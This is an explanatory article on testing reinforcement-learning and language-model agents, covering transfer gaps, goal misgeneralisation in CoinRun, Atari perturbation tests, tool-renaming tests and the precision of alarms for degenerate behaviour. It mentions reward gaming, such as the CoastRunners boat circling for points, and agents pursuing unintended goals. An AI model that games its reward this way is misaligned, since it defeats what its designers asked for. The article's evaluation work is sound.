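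In CoinRun the gap was only 0.02 points out of 10, much smaller than in the older results. However, these agents had trained for just 8 million steps and collected the coin in about 57 percent of unseen levels, compared with 33 percent for random play. Cobbe and colleagues had already noticed that some Procgen gaps were small only because the agents did poorly on both the training levels and the unseen ones.

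An agent's score in new environments also depends on how it picks its actions at test time. In the game Miner, agents that drew actions from their learned probabilities scored 5.93 on unseen levels. The same agents scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action may repeat a failing sequence that an occasional random action would break, though the experiments do not isolate the cause. An evaluator who didn't know which rule the software used could easily mistake a fairly capable agent for a useless one.

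### Why idling passes

Suppose a game gives one point for each step survived, up to 100, and rocks fall everywhere except in one sheltered corner. In training, the shelter is always in the north-west. In the test, it appears in each of the four corners equally often.

One agent has memorised the way to the north-west corner and scores 100 in training. In the test it scores 100 a quarter of the time and, say, 20 otherwise, for an average of 40. A second agent looks for the shelter, which lowers its score by a few points. A third stands in the middle and lasts 30 steps on average in any layout.

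| Agent | Training | New layouts | Gap | Advantage over idling in new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the corner | 100 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Looks for shelter | 95 | 90 | 5 | 60 |
| Idles | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The test exposes the memorised corner, which looked like the best policy in training. But anyone who ranked the agents by their gaps would put the idle one first. Comparing each score with that of an idle agent corrects the ranking. (The moving doors in the haunted-house task likewise made a memorised route useless.)

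This correction doesn't help if idling already earns the maximum score. With no rocks, the idle agent would score 100 in every layout. A transfer test also doesn't fix a faulty reward. If every course in CoastRunners had a lagoon with three targets, an agent that had learned to circle might score well on all of them without finishing a race.

The path an agent takes in a new environment can be more informative than its score. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes ForageWorld, where an agent has to find food and water while avoiding predators, and every death moves it to a newly generated arena. The trained agents began each episode by making loops from the starting point, covering a new direction each time. Later they mostly travelled directly between food patches they had already found. Neither idling nor a memorised route would produce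 that pattern, because the food is in different places in each arena. The performance curves showed that the agents had learned well but did not reveal this strategy.

### Lost skill or wrong goal?

CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the far end of the level, so held-out levels cannot show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skill but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent can no longer do anything sensible. Their slides give the example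 of a CoinRun agent that failed when the contrast of the image was changed.

The return doesn't distinguish these failures, because an agent that dies at the first obstacle and one that runs past the coin both earn nothing. Suppose two agents each collect the coin in 30 of 100 test levels, for an average of 3 points. One dies in 65 of the other levels and reaches the end in 5. The other dies in 3 and reaches the end in 67. The first needs to get better at the game, while the second plays well but needs to learn to go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted how often an agent died or got stuck separately from how often it reached the end without the coin. They also estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, since some successes in the test are luck.

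Moving the coin shows that the agent wasn't simply seeking it, but leaves several other goals possible, such as reaching the wall behind the coin. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

Other games separated other features:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
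- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time.
- An agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful it went out of its way to collect all of them, although it could use only half.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. It compares how probable the agent's path τ is under two mixtures, one of agents pursuing various goals R and one of arbitrary fixed policies d:

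p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d),

where η gives the weight of each goal or policy. If the return is low but p_agent is higher on average, the diagnosis is a wrong goal. In a small grid world, the negative log-probability of a path to the goal's old position was 14.1 under the first mixture and 30 under the second, so the test classed it as goal-directed. For an agent that got stuck, the values were 72 and 69, which pointed to lost skill. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

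More varied training helps if the variation is of the right kind. Training on thousands of different levels did not prevent the problem when the coin was always at the end, but placing the coin at random in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a method that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If 1 percent of levels have a misplaced coin worth 10 points, ignoring it lowers the average return by only 0.1 points, but the shortfall on those levels is the full 10. In generated grid worlds, training on randomly drawn levels still led to goal misgeneralisation, while methods based on the shortfall were more robust, though not perfect.

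### Misreading the image or choosing badly

Many agents that play from images work in two stages. An encoder extracts features from the image, and a second part of the network, the head, chooses an action from them. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much of a transfer failure belongs to each stage by retraining parts of the agent in the test environment. Let V₀ be the original agent's return there, V₁ its return after retraining only the head, and V₂ the return of an agent trained there in full. Then

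recognition regret = V₂ − V₁, decision regret = V₁ − V₀,

and the two add up to the total shortfall, V₂ − V₀. If the encoder has discarded something essential, no head can recover it, and the recognition regret is high. If the essential information is still there but the head misuses it, the decision regret is high.

Their example is a small maze in which the agent must pick up a key and open a door to reach the goal. In training, a red door was always in the north of the wall, a green one in the centre and a blue one in the south. In the test, every door was grey. The researchers compared three agents that received differently filtered images. All three did almost perfectly in training. The maximum regret is 1.

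| What the agent sees | Total | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| False doors that hide the real one's position | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Keys and doors always grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that couldn't tell where the door was had learned to go by colour, so its features were of little use in a grey maze. The agent with the original image had kept the position as well as the colour, but it treated each grey maze as unfamiliar. Its loss was mostly decision regret, although the share varied a lot between runs. Hiding the colours from the encoder solved the problem completely, so a high decision regret does not mean that the head is the only part to fix.

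In a second example, a circuit that earns points becomes useless when the agent starts from a different place. There are three places, 0, 1 and 2, and only place 2 gives a point. Moving forward takes the agent from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 0. Moving back takes it down one place, or leaves it at 0 if it is already there. Starting from 0, the best plan is to move forward twice and then alternate between back and forward, which earns a point every second step. An agent can follow this plan by reading a clock in the corner of the image and ignoring where it is. If it starts from place 1 instead, the same moves take it to place 2 once and then back and forth between 0 and 1 for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 0.9, when 4.74 was possible. All of the loss is decision regret, because a retrained head could use the same clock to follow the right plan.

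Comparing the agent with one trained in the test environment also helps when the two environments differ in difficulty. An agent that scores 80 in both has no generalisation gap, but if an agent trained in the new environment scores 98 there, the first agent falls 18 points short. Even this comparison can make an agent look better than it is if the test is so easy that weak agents score close to the best. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) reports out-of-distribution gaps of at most 7 percent on one kind of task, but notes that the test tasks may have been easier because their states changed less often.

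### New tasks for language-model agents

Language-model agents can attempt new tasks because their instructions, observations and actions are all text. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. The table shows the percentage-point change in score in the training environment and the average change across the other four.

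| Trained on | 3B model, same | 3B model, others | 7B model, same | 7B model, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions) | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting) | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household) | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The agent improved mostly in the environment where it had trained. Training in one environment also lowered some scores in others, which the averages don't show. For example, training the larger model on BabyAI cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Transfer within an environment was far better. When that model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

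In preliminary experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that scores in unseen environments fell as the score in the training environment rose. They had first prepared their model to have some success in every test environment, so its scores may have had more room to fall. Realistic training did not always transfer best. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the agent better for simulated laboratory work than training on ALFWorld, whose household tasks are much more like that work.

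Liu and colleagues link good transfer to environments that require long plans and present a lot of information at each step. Their comparison of four environments is weak evidence for this, but they also tested the role of information directly by adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to the observations during training. This consistently improved transfer, presumably because the agent had to learn which details mattered.

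Xi and colleagues also trained agents in one environment after another. The agents improved in each new environment and forgot little of the earlier ones. This shows that they could still adapt to a new environment after training in another, but not that they could do the new task before training on it.

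## What happens when one thing is changed?

A perturbation test changes one feature of a familiar environment and compares the same agent's behaviour before and after the change. A transfer test usually changes many features at once, so a failure shows that the agent relied on something in its training environment but doesn't identify what.

### A controlled experiment

The agent's network stays fixed, and the evaluator runs both conditions with the same random seeds, the numbers that start the environment's random-number generator. Each episode then begins identically in both conditions, and the evaluator averages the differences between paired scores. If the scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ, the standard error over n pairs is

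√((σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n).

With 30 pairs of games and a standard deviation of 10 points in each condition, the standard error of the mean difference is 2.6 points if the paired scores are uncorrelated and 1.2 points if their correlation (ρ) is 0.8. Pairing helps less in long episodes, because the two games diverge once the agent acts differently. Running the unchanged environment twice with different seeds also shows how much the score varies by chance.

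The evaluator should write down a prediction in advance, since almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. The prediction depends on the kind of change:

- An irrelevant change, such as repainting a wall. A competent agent should do as well as before. A drop shows that the agent relied on the old colour.
- A simplification, such as removing an enemy. A competent agent should do at least as well as before, and added difficulty cannot explain a drop.
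- A change that requires a new response, such as locking the usual door. A competent agent should act differently. One that keeps pushing at the locked door is following a habit.

An idle agent does the same thing whatever happens, so it passes a test that repaints a wall and usually one that removes an enemy. A test can detect an idle agent only if the change requires a new response.

### Atari games made easier

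Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether agents that play Atari games well still do so when the games become easier. They used 32 variants of 17 games, with one to four variants per game. Most variants simplified the game or changed colours. The games' source code is not public, so the software changes the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play, a method that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HackAtari*.

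Six algorithms learned from screen images. DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN estimate how much future reward each action will bring, while PPO and IMPALA also adjust the policy directly. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. All the agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games only. Each agent then played every version for ten episodes with each of three seeds, or 30 episodes per condition. The reported scores average the middle half of the results, so a few unusually high scores cannot dominate the average.

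For comparison, 128 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes, then played one variant for another 15. The table shows scores before and after the change for three of the algorithms and for people.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: enemy stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
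| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
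| StarGunner: no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Raw scores can mislead because some variants pay out more points. In Asterix, replacing the hero with his friend Obelix raises even a random agent's score from 219 to 2,063. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the random agent's score R from the score M in each version:

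change = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|

PPO's score in Asterix fell from 8,588 to 5,594, a drop of 35 percent in raw points but 58 percent by this formula.

By the same measure, IMPALA lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 variants that people also played. Blüml and colleagues report even larger drops for the other algorithms. Going by their published scores, PPO did worse in all 15 variants and lost more than half of its score in 13. People improved in 13. The exceptions were the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man and a version of the robbery game BankHeist with constant police pursuit, neither of which is clearly easier than the original.

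Some changes did not hurt the agents' play. DQN's score in StarGunner rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stood still. In Breakout, PPO played as well as before when all the bricks turned red, but could hardly play when the paddle and ball turned red. Comparing such variants shows which features an agent relies on.

### A shortcut in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The score in the table is the agent's points minus the enemy's. The enemy follows a fixed rule, moving its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above. The enemy paddle's height therefore closely follows the ball's, so an agent can judge where the ball is by looking at either. Ordinary play doesn't show which one the agent uses. Heatmaps of what influences its decisions don't either, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

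The variant separates the two cues by keeping the enemy's paddle still while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent that relies on the paddle therefore gets out-of-date information, while one that watches the ball loses nothing. DQN went from winning about 21–2 to losing about 6–21, a drop of 86 percent by the formula. PPO's drop was almost as large, which suggests that both had relied on the enemy. IMPALA's small drop could be due to chance. Two versions of PPO that saw only masks marking the objects fell from 18 and 19 points to 12, so the game does not force an agent to depend so heavily on the shortcut.

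The agents may instead have been confused, because they had never seen the ball approach while the enemy stood still. Earlier work found that hiding the enemy also lowers performance, but a screen without the enemy is unfamiliar too. A more precise test, proposed here rather than taken from a published experiment, would keep the enemy's paddle a fixed distance above the ball. An agent that relies on the enemy should place its own paddle too high, while a confused agent should miss both above and below the ball.

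### Is the test fair?

The collapse in Boxing may well have happened because the agents trained on a fixed set of images. They never saw a red boxer, and nothing in training taught them that colour was irrelevant. Even so, an agent that can box in only one colour has a serious weakness. PPO also receives its images in greyscale, so a new colour reaches it as a change in brightness, which could make an object hard to see. An evaluator should therefore check the images the agent receives.

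Unfamiliar colours cannot explain all the failures. The two PPO agents that saw object masks still scored 80 and 96 in Boxing when the player turned red. But in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, both fell from 33 crossings to zero when the cars stopped moving. Human players improved from 18 to 36 with the same change.

A variant might also be impossible for this kind of network to learn, so Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on the variants themselves. In Pong with the motionless enemy, PPO scored 18.1 points when trained on that version and −12.6 when trained on the original. In Kangaroo, the player can earn points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit or climbing to a baby kangaroo, and Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritise fighting over the rescue. PPO scored zero in the version without enemies even when trained on it, probably because it never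 reached a reward by chance. People did well on that version. The Kangaroo results therefore show that the agents had not learned to make the climb, but not that they would have learned it without the monkeys.

The comparison with people has several weaknesses. People could learn during the 15-minute test, while the agents' networks were fixed. People also always played the variant last, after more practice. The instructions reproduced in the paper describe the modification ("All cars are stopped"), so at least some players knew what would change. People had more room to improve, since they scored 8 in Breakout where PPO scored 391. In Pong, DQN was only about three points behind people even after its collapse.

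These weaknesses matter less if the human scores are used only to check that a variant is no harder than the original. Fifteen minutes of practice might hide a slight increase in difficulty, but it is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in Kangaroo scores. Supporting the broader claim about human intelligence in the paper's title would require players who didn't know about the change, a random order of versions, and agents that could also keep learning.

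Testing a single variant can also mislead. In two versions of Freeway with stopped cars, PPO made about 7 crossings in the one that people played but 39 in the other, where the cars were in different positions. In Space Invaders, i-DQN scored 3,225 in the original game, 3,853 with the shields shifted by one pixel and 1,037 with them shifted by three. Testing several sizes of a change shows where performance drops.

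Blüml and colleagues describe their three seeds in one place as evaluation seeds and in another as separately trained agents. Either way, three are too few to show how often training produces the shortcut.

### Designs for testing degenerate behaviour

The tests below are designed to detect dark rooms, shelters and loops, which the Atari variants were not meant to do. They are designs rather than published findings, although the duplicate blocker in *DeLoop* was a version of the loop test.

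| Suspected behaviour | Change | Competent agent | Degenerate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter-hiding | Open the shelter to the world outside | Keeps the disturbances under control | Finds another shelter, or its observations become much more varied |
| Dark-room seeking | Make each step in the dark room costly | Continues its task | Stays and pays, or moves to the next quiet place |
| Wasteful looping | Block the repeated action | Tries something that makes progress | Keeps proposing the same action, or a trivial variation |
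| Noise-watching | Replace live noise with a short, repeating recording | Ignores both | Keeps watching live noise, but leaves the recording once it can predict it |

In the earlier example of a particle that jumps among 16 cells, opening the shelter distinguishes an agent that stopped the particle from one that hid from it. If the agent stopped the particle, opening the shelter changes almost nothing. If the agent was hiding and can now see the particle, its observation entropy rises from 0 towards 4 bits. But if the designer wanted only the agent's own safety, finding another shelter is the right response.

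A penalty for staying in the dark room works only if the agent can respond to it. A fixed network can't react to a penalty it doesn't observe, so the evaluator should either make the penalty visible in a familiar form, such as a falling battery gauge, or let the agent continue training. If training continues, the evaluator can raise the penalty until the agent leaves. An agent that minimises surprise and expects 3 bits per step outside the room and none inside should stay until the penalty exceeds the equivalent of 3 bits per step. An agent that leaves may still do nothing useful, so its later behaviour matters too.

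The test for loops should record the actions the agent proposes as well as those it executes, because a blocker that stops repeated actions keeps them out of the log even if the agent remains stuck. A second test should make repetition the right choice. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, includes a suitable change in which the first tool call returns a timeout message. A competent agent should usually try again, but one that has learned never to repeat itself may give up.

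To test for noise-watching, the recording must be short enough for the agent to learn, and the agent must still be learning. Suppose the recording consists of 16 different images in a fixed order. During the first pass it looks like live noise, and its entropy is 4 bits. After enough passes, the agent can predict each image from the one before, so a reward for prediction error disappears. If the agent watches both screens for equally long, it may not be attracted to unpredictability, or its model may be too weak to learn the sequence.

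### Easy questions asked in different ways

Language models can answer a question correctly and then fail on a close variant. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 simple questions about text and images, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations in its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

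The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they scored 100 percent. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

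The lower consistency score does not by itself show that the variations caused errors. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gives four correct answers in a row only 88.5 percent of the time, even if the question never changes. To measure the effect of rewording, an evaluator has to compare the error rate on repeats of one question with the error rate on its variants.

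Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the questions are also not a fair sample of easy ones. The exam doesn't test how an agent behaves over many steps, because they limited it to single answers so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools.

For agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose separate measures of consistency and robustness in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of repeated runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Robustness is

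min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1).

In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect consistency score, because it passes or fails the same tasks every time. It passes some of τ-bench's airline tasks, and its robustness on that set of tasks would also be 1, since faulty tools and reworded requests don't affect its results. Rabanser and colleagues designed these measures to be independent of accuracy, so evaluators need to report accuracy alongside them.

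### Perturbing the tools

For language-model agents, the closest parallel to the Pong experiment is renaming their tools. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, replaced the names of the available actions with synonyms or meaningless symbols in 16 environments. They kept the tasks, the effects of the actions and the written descriptions of the actions the same. An agent that reads the descriptions should cope, but one that has memorised the old names should fail.

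AgentLM-14b, which had trained on recorded runs from the same environments, scored 61.2 in the online shopping environment. When the tools were renamed, its score fell to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which did not have that training, scored 46 with the original names and more than 50 with either set of new ones. Some agents that failed kept calling tools by their old names, a loop that would never have shown up in the original environment.

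Training on recorded runs could leave an agent worse at tasks when the names changed. Qwen3-8B's score on household tasks rose from 46 to 51 after such training. With new names, the trained model scored about 37, while the untrained one scored 47 with synonyms and 52 with symbols. However, GPT-5-mini, which had no special training in these environments, also fell from 36.2 to 1.3 in the shopping environment when the names became symbols, so a collapse doesn't prove that an agent memorised the names from recorded runs.

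In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models with a wider range of changes. They altered one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier steps, or the descriptions of the tools. In each case they removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error. They applied the resulting 12 combinations to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. When necessary information was missing, the agent could still succeed by asking for it.

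When the tasks were altered, the average score on professional tasks in banking, consulting and law fell from 70.3 to 55.0. On tasks that involved everyday software, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered professional tasks, 88, but also the largest drop, to 47. GPT-5.6-Sol had a similar unaltered score, 85.5, but fell only to 80.6, so the difference in their drops could not be predicted from their unaltered scores.

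Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task and failed on the altered one. In 27 of them, the agent gave no sign in its written reasoning that anything might be wrong. They ran each version of a task only once, so some of the 30 failures may have been due to chance. Running the original tasks a second time would show how many successes disappear without any change.

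The size of an edit did not reliably predict its effect. A false tool description lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a tool with a false description still runs without an error message.

Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs also used 73 percent more tokens on average after a change, although the median hardly moved. A few very long runs, which success rates alone would not reveal, caused the increase. Xu and colleagues describe some of the longest as loop-like.

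Finding the step where a run first goes wrong can show what needs fixing. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), for example, distinguishes between choosing the wrong tool, giving it the wrong arguments and misreading its result. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) uses perturbations to train agents. They practise with renamed tools, unexpected results and unsolvable tasks, where the right response is to stop. The training changes were generated without knowledge of those in the test. This precaution matters for any perturbation test because an agent can memorise the variants, as Blüml and colleagues warn about their own Atari games.

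## How should the measures be combined and checked?

An evaluator should read the measures together with a record of whether the agent did its task, because each measure misses some kind of degenerate behaviour. If the measures are used to trigger an automatic alarm, the evaluator should first test it on runs already known to be good or bad, to find out how many of its alarms are false and how many bad runs it misses.

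### The example logs in one table

The table collects the results for the four example logs. The last row adds a fifth agent, a courier that walks once along a corridor of 16 cells and delivers a parcel at the end. A step counts as repeated if the same action has already led to the same result.

| Agent | Observation entropy (bits) | Repeated steps | New transitions | Energy | New transitions per unit of energy | Realised empowerment (bits per step) |
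|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 14 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Looping | 2 | 11 | 4 | 15 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Noise-watching | 4 | 0 | 15 | 1.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Exploring | 3 | 0 | 15 | 14.1 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| Courier | 4 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Realised empowerment is the only measure that singles out the explorer among the first four agents. The noise-watching agent scores higher on entropy and on new transitions per unit of energy, and it ties with the explorer on repeated steps and new transitions. The explorer's energy use is just below the looping agent's.

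The courier took the shortest route and delivered the parcel, but it would fail a test that relied on realised empowerment because it used only one action in each cell. It has the same entropy, repeated steps, new transitions and realised empowerment as the noise-watching agent, and the same energy use as the looping agent. The table does not record whether the parcel arrived, which is the most important fact.

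A rule with conditions works better than adding up the columns. For example, entropy plus new transitions minus repeated steps comes to 18 for the explorer and 19 for the noise-watching agent. A better rule flags a run if more than half of its steps are repeats, or if its realised empowerment is zero and the agent did not complete its task. If the explorer's task was to map the corridor, this rule flags the idle, looping and noise-watching agents and clears the other two. However, it is easy to find a rule that fits five logs, and this one would wrongly flag a program that keeps reading a steady thermometer.

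### Testing an alarm on known runs

An alarm should fire on an idle agent wherever idling is a failure, and it should rarely fire on an expert. The expert can be a skilled person or a scripted program that reads the full state, like the oracle in the two-room experiment. A random agent shows which metric values an agent can reach without skill. As the courier example illustrates, the expert is necessary because an evaluator who tested only idle agents might conclude that zero realised empowerment always means trouble.

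The evaluator also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the same method can succeed in one run and fail in the next. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) trained agents in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid games. In one game, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Agents trained only on the game's reward failed in two of ten runs. Their average final reward was about 0.78, which represented neither the failed runs nor the successful ones, since a successful agent earns around 0.95. If the true failure rate were 20 percent, an evaluator who trained only three agents would have a 51 percent chance of seeing no failures.

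To measure how often an alarm is right, people have to label a sample of runs as degenerate or not. They should follow a written definition and should not know which runs the alarm flagged. If two people label the same runs independently, their disagreements show where the definition is vague. The evaluator should then choose the alarm's thresholds on some of the labelled runs and measure its performance on the others. Two numbers describe that performance:

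- Precision is the share of flagged runs that really are degenerate.
- Recall is the share of degenerate runs that the alarm flags.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that 2 percent of an agent's runs are degenerate, and that a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 runs, 20 are degenerate and the detector catches 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 healthy runs. Only 18 of its 67 alarms are right, a precision of 27 percent. In general, if b is the share of degenerate runs, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate,

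precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

The same detector would have a precision of 95 percent on a test set in which half of the runs were degenerate. A good result on such a set is therefore weak evidence of how often the alarm will be right in ordinary use. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the detector classifies 94.9 percent of the 1,000 runs correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would be correct for 98 percent.

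A precision of 27 percent may be acceptable if the alarm only selects runs for a closer look. Suppose a second test, such as a perturbation test, also catches 90 percent of degenerate runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy ones. If the two tests make independent errors, applying the second to the 67 flagged runs raises precision to 87 percent. Recall drops to 81 percent because a degenerate run is now detected only if both tests flag it.

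Running many alarms at once produces more false alarms. If five independent alarms each flag 5 percent of healthy runs, 23 percent of those runs will set off at least one. Requiring at least two alarms to agree would cut this to 2.3 percent, but diagnostic measures are rarely independent. For example, entropy and information gain rose and fell almost together in the Atari and Minecraft logs, so agreement between those two would add little evidence.

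Recall is also hard to measure when failures are rare. If the alarm catches 18 of 20 degenerate runs, its true recall could plausibly be from 68 to 99 percent. An evaluator can narrow this range by adding runs from agents known to be degenerate, as long as those runs resemble the failures that occur in practice. The evaluator still has to use ordinary runs to estimate the false-alarm rate and the share of runs that are degenerate.

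Reports from working systems often measure something other than precision or recall. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that analyses DNA-sequencing data. When the software detects that the agent keeps repeating a tool call, it tells the agent to stop and write a summary. It did this 14 times in six sessions. The loop ended in 12 cases, and in the other two the agent continued until it reached its call limit. The intervention therefore usually worked once a loop was detected, but these counts don't measure how many loops the detector missed. The detector never fired on steps without a repeated call, but it was designed to fire only on repeated calls, so this doesn't show whether it also flags useful repeats.

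### An automated fault detector

Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, built a tool that monitors an agent during training, checks for symptoms of a fault and suggests likely causes. Several of its checks concern degenerate behaviour:

- Action stagnation: the agent repeats an action more than ten times in an episode, or repeats the same sequence of actions from one episode to the next.
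- Repeated states: in the last fifth of training, the same states recur within an episode or across successive episodes.
- Abnormal entropy: the randomness of the agent's choices rises or stays flat in the first fifth of training, changes quickly in the last fifth, or fluctuates throughout. (Bouchoucha and colleagues call this "state entropy", but their definition describes policy entropy.)
- Low reward: in the last fifth of training, the agent is stuck at a low reward, or episodes reach the step limit while the average reward is still poor.

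In the example logs, the check for action stagnation would flag the idle, looping and noise-watching agents but not the explorer, which moves seven times in each direction. However, it would also flag the courier, and the explorer too if the corridor had 12 cells. The threshold is also a problem in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. Because there are only two actions, any episode longer than 20 steps must contain one of them more than ten times. The check makes sense there only if it counts consecutive repeats or the user changes the threshold, as the tool allows. Bouchoucha and colleagues took some thresholds from earlier work and tuned others by trial and error.

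RLExplorer was first tested on faulty programs posted on Stack Overflow, a programming help site. Of 426 posts, only 11 contained a suitable fault that could be reproduced. These programs had 12 faults, and the tool's diagnosis matched the accepted answer for 10 of them, or 83 percent. It did not identify a missing component in a neural network or an error in the calculation of discounted rewards, though in the second case it did warn that learning was going badly. Running the tool increased training time by 16.2 percent on average.

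The 83 percent measures recall, and with 12 faults the true value could plausibly lie between 52 and 98 percent. Precision is unknown because every program in the test was faulty. RLExplorer also raised warnings about problems that the posts did not mention. Bouchoucha and colleagues checked these by hand and judged them generally related to the main fault, but they acknowledge that they could not measure the false-alarm rate. Nine of the 11 programs played CartPole, so the test covers few environments. The faults were coding mistakes, such as reducing exploration too quickly. The boat that circled for points in CoastRunners had no such mistake in its learning algorithm, so the test doesn't show whether RLExplorer would catch a case like that.

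In a second test, 15 developers looked for five faults that Bouchoucha and colleagues had planted in a CartPole program. The developers first searched by hand for 15 minutes and found 0.87 faults on average, and six found none. They then used RLExplorer for ten minutes and found another 3.13 on average. Seven developers had found all five faults by the end.

The tool probably helped, since a gain that large in less time is hard to attribute to practice alone. But everyone searched by hand first, so they already knew the program when they began using RLExplorer. The planted faults were also of kinds that the tool checks for, and Bouchoucha and colleagues had marked the faults' locations in the code. A fairer comparison would have half the developers start with the tool and include faults it doesn't check for.

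### Entropy as telemetry

Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes recording several entropies for language-model agents and treating them as "telemetry rather than as quality scores". Telemetry is the routine measurement of a system in use. The proposed measures include the entropy of the agent's actions and tool choices, and information gain where the agent states its beliefs as probabilities. Two others compare repeated runs, with trajectory entropy measuring the variety of complete sequences of steps and outcome entropy measuring the variety of results.

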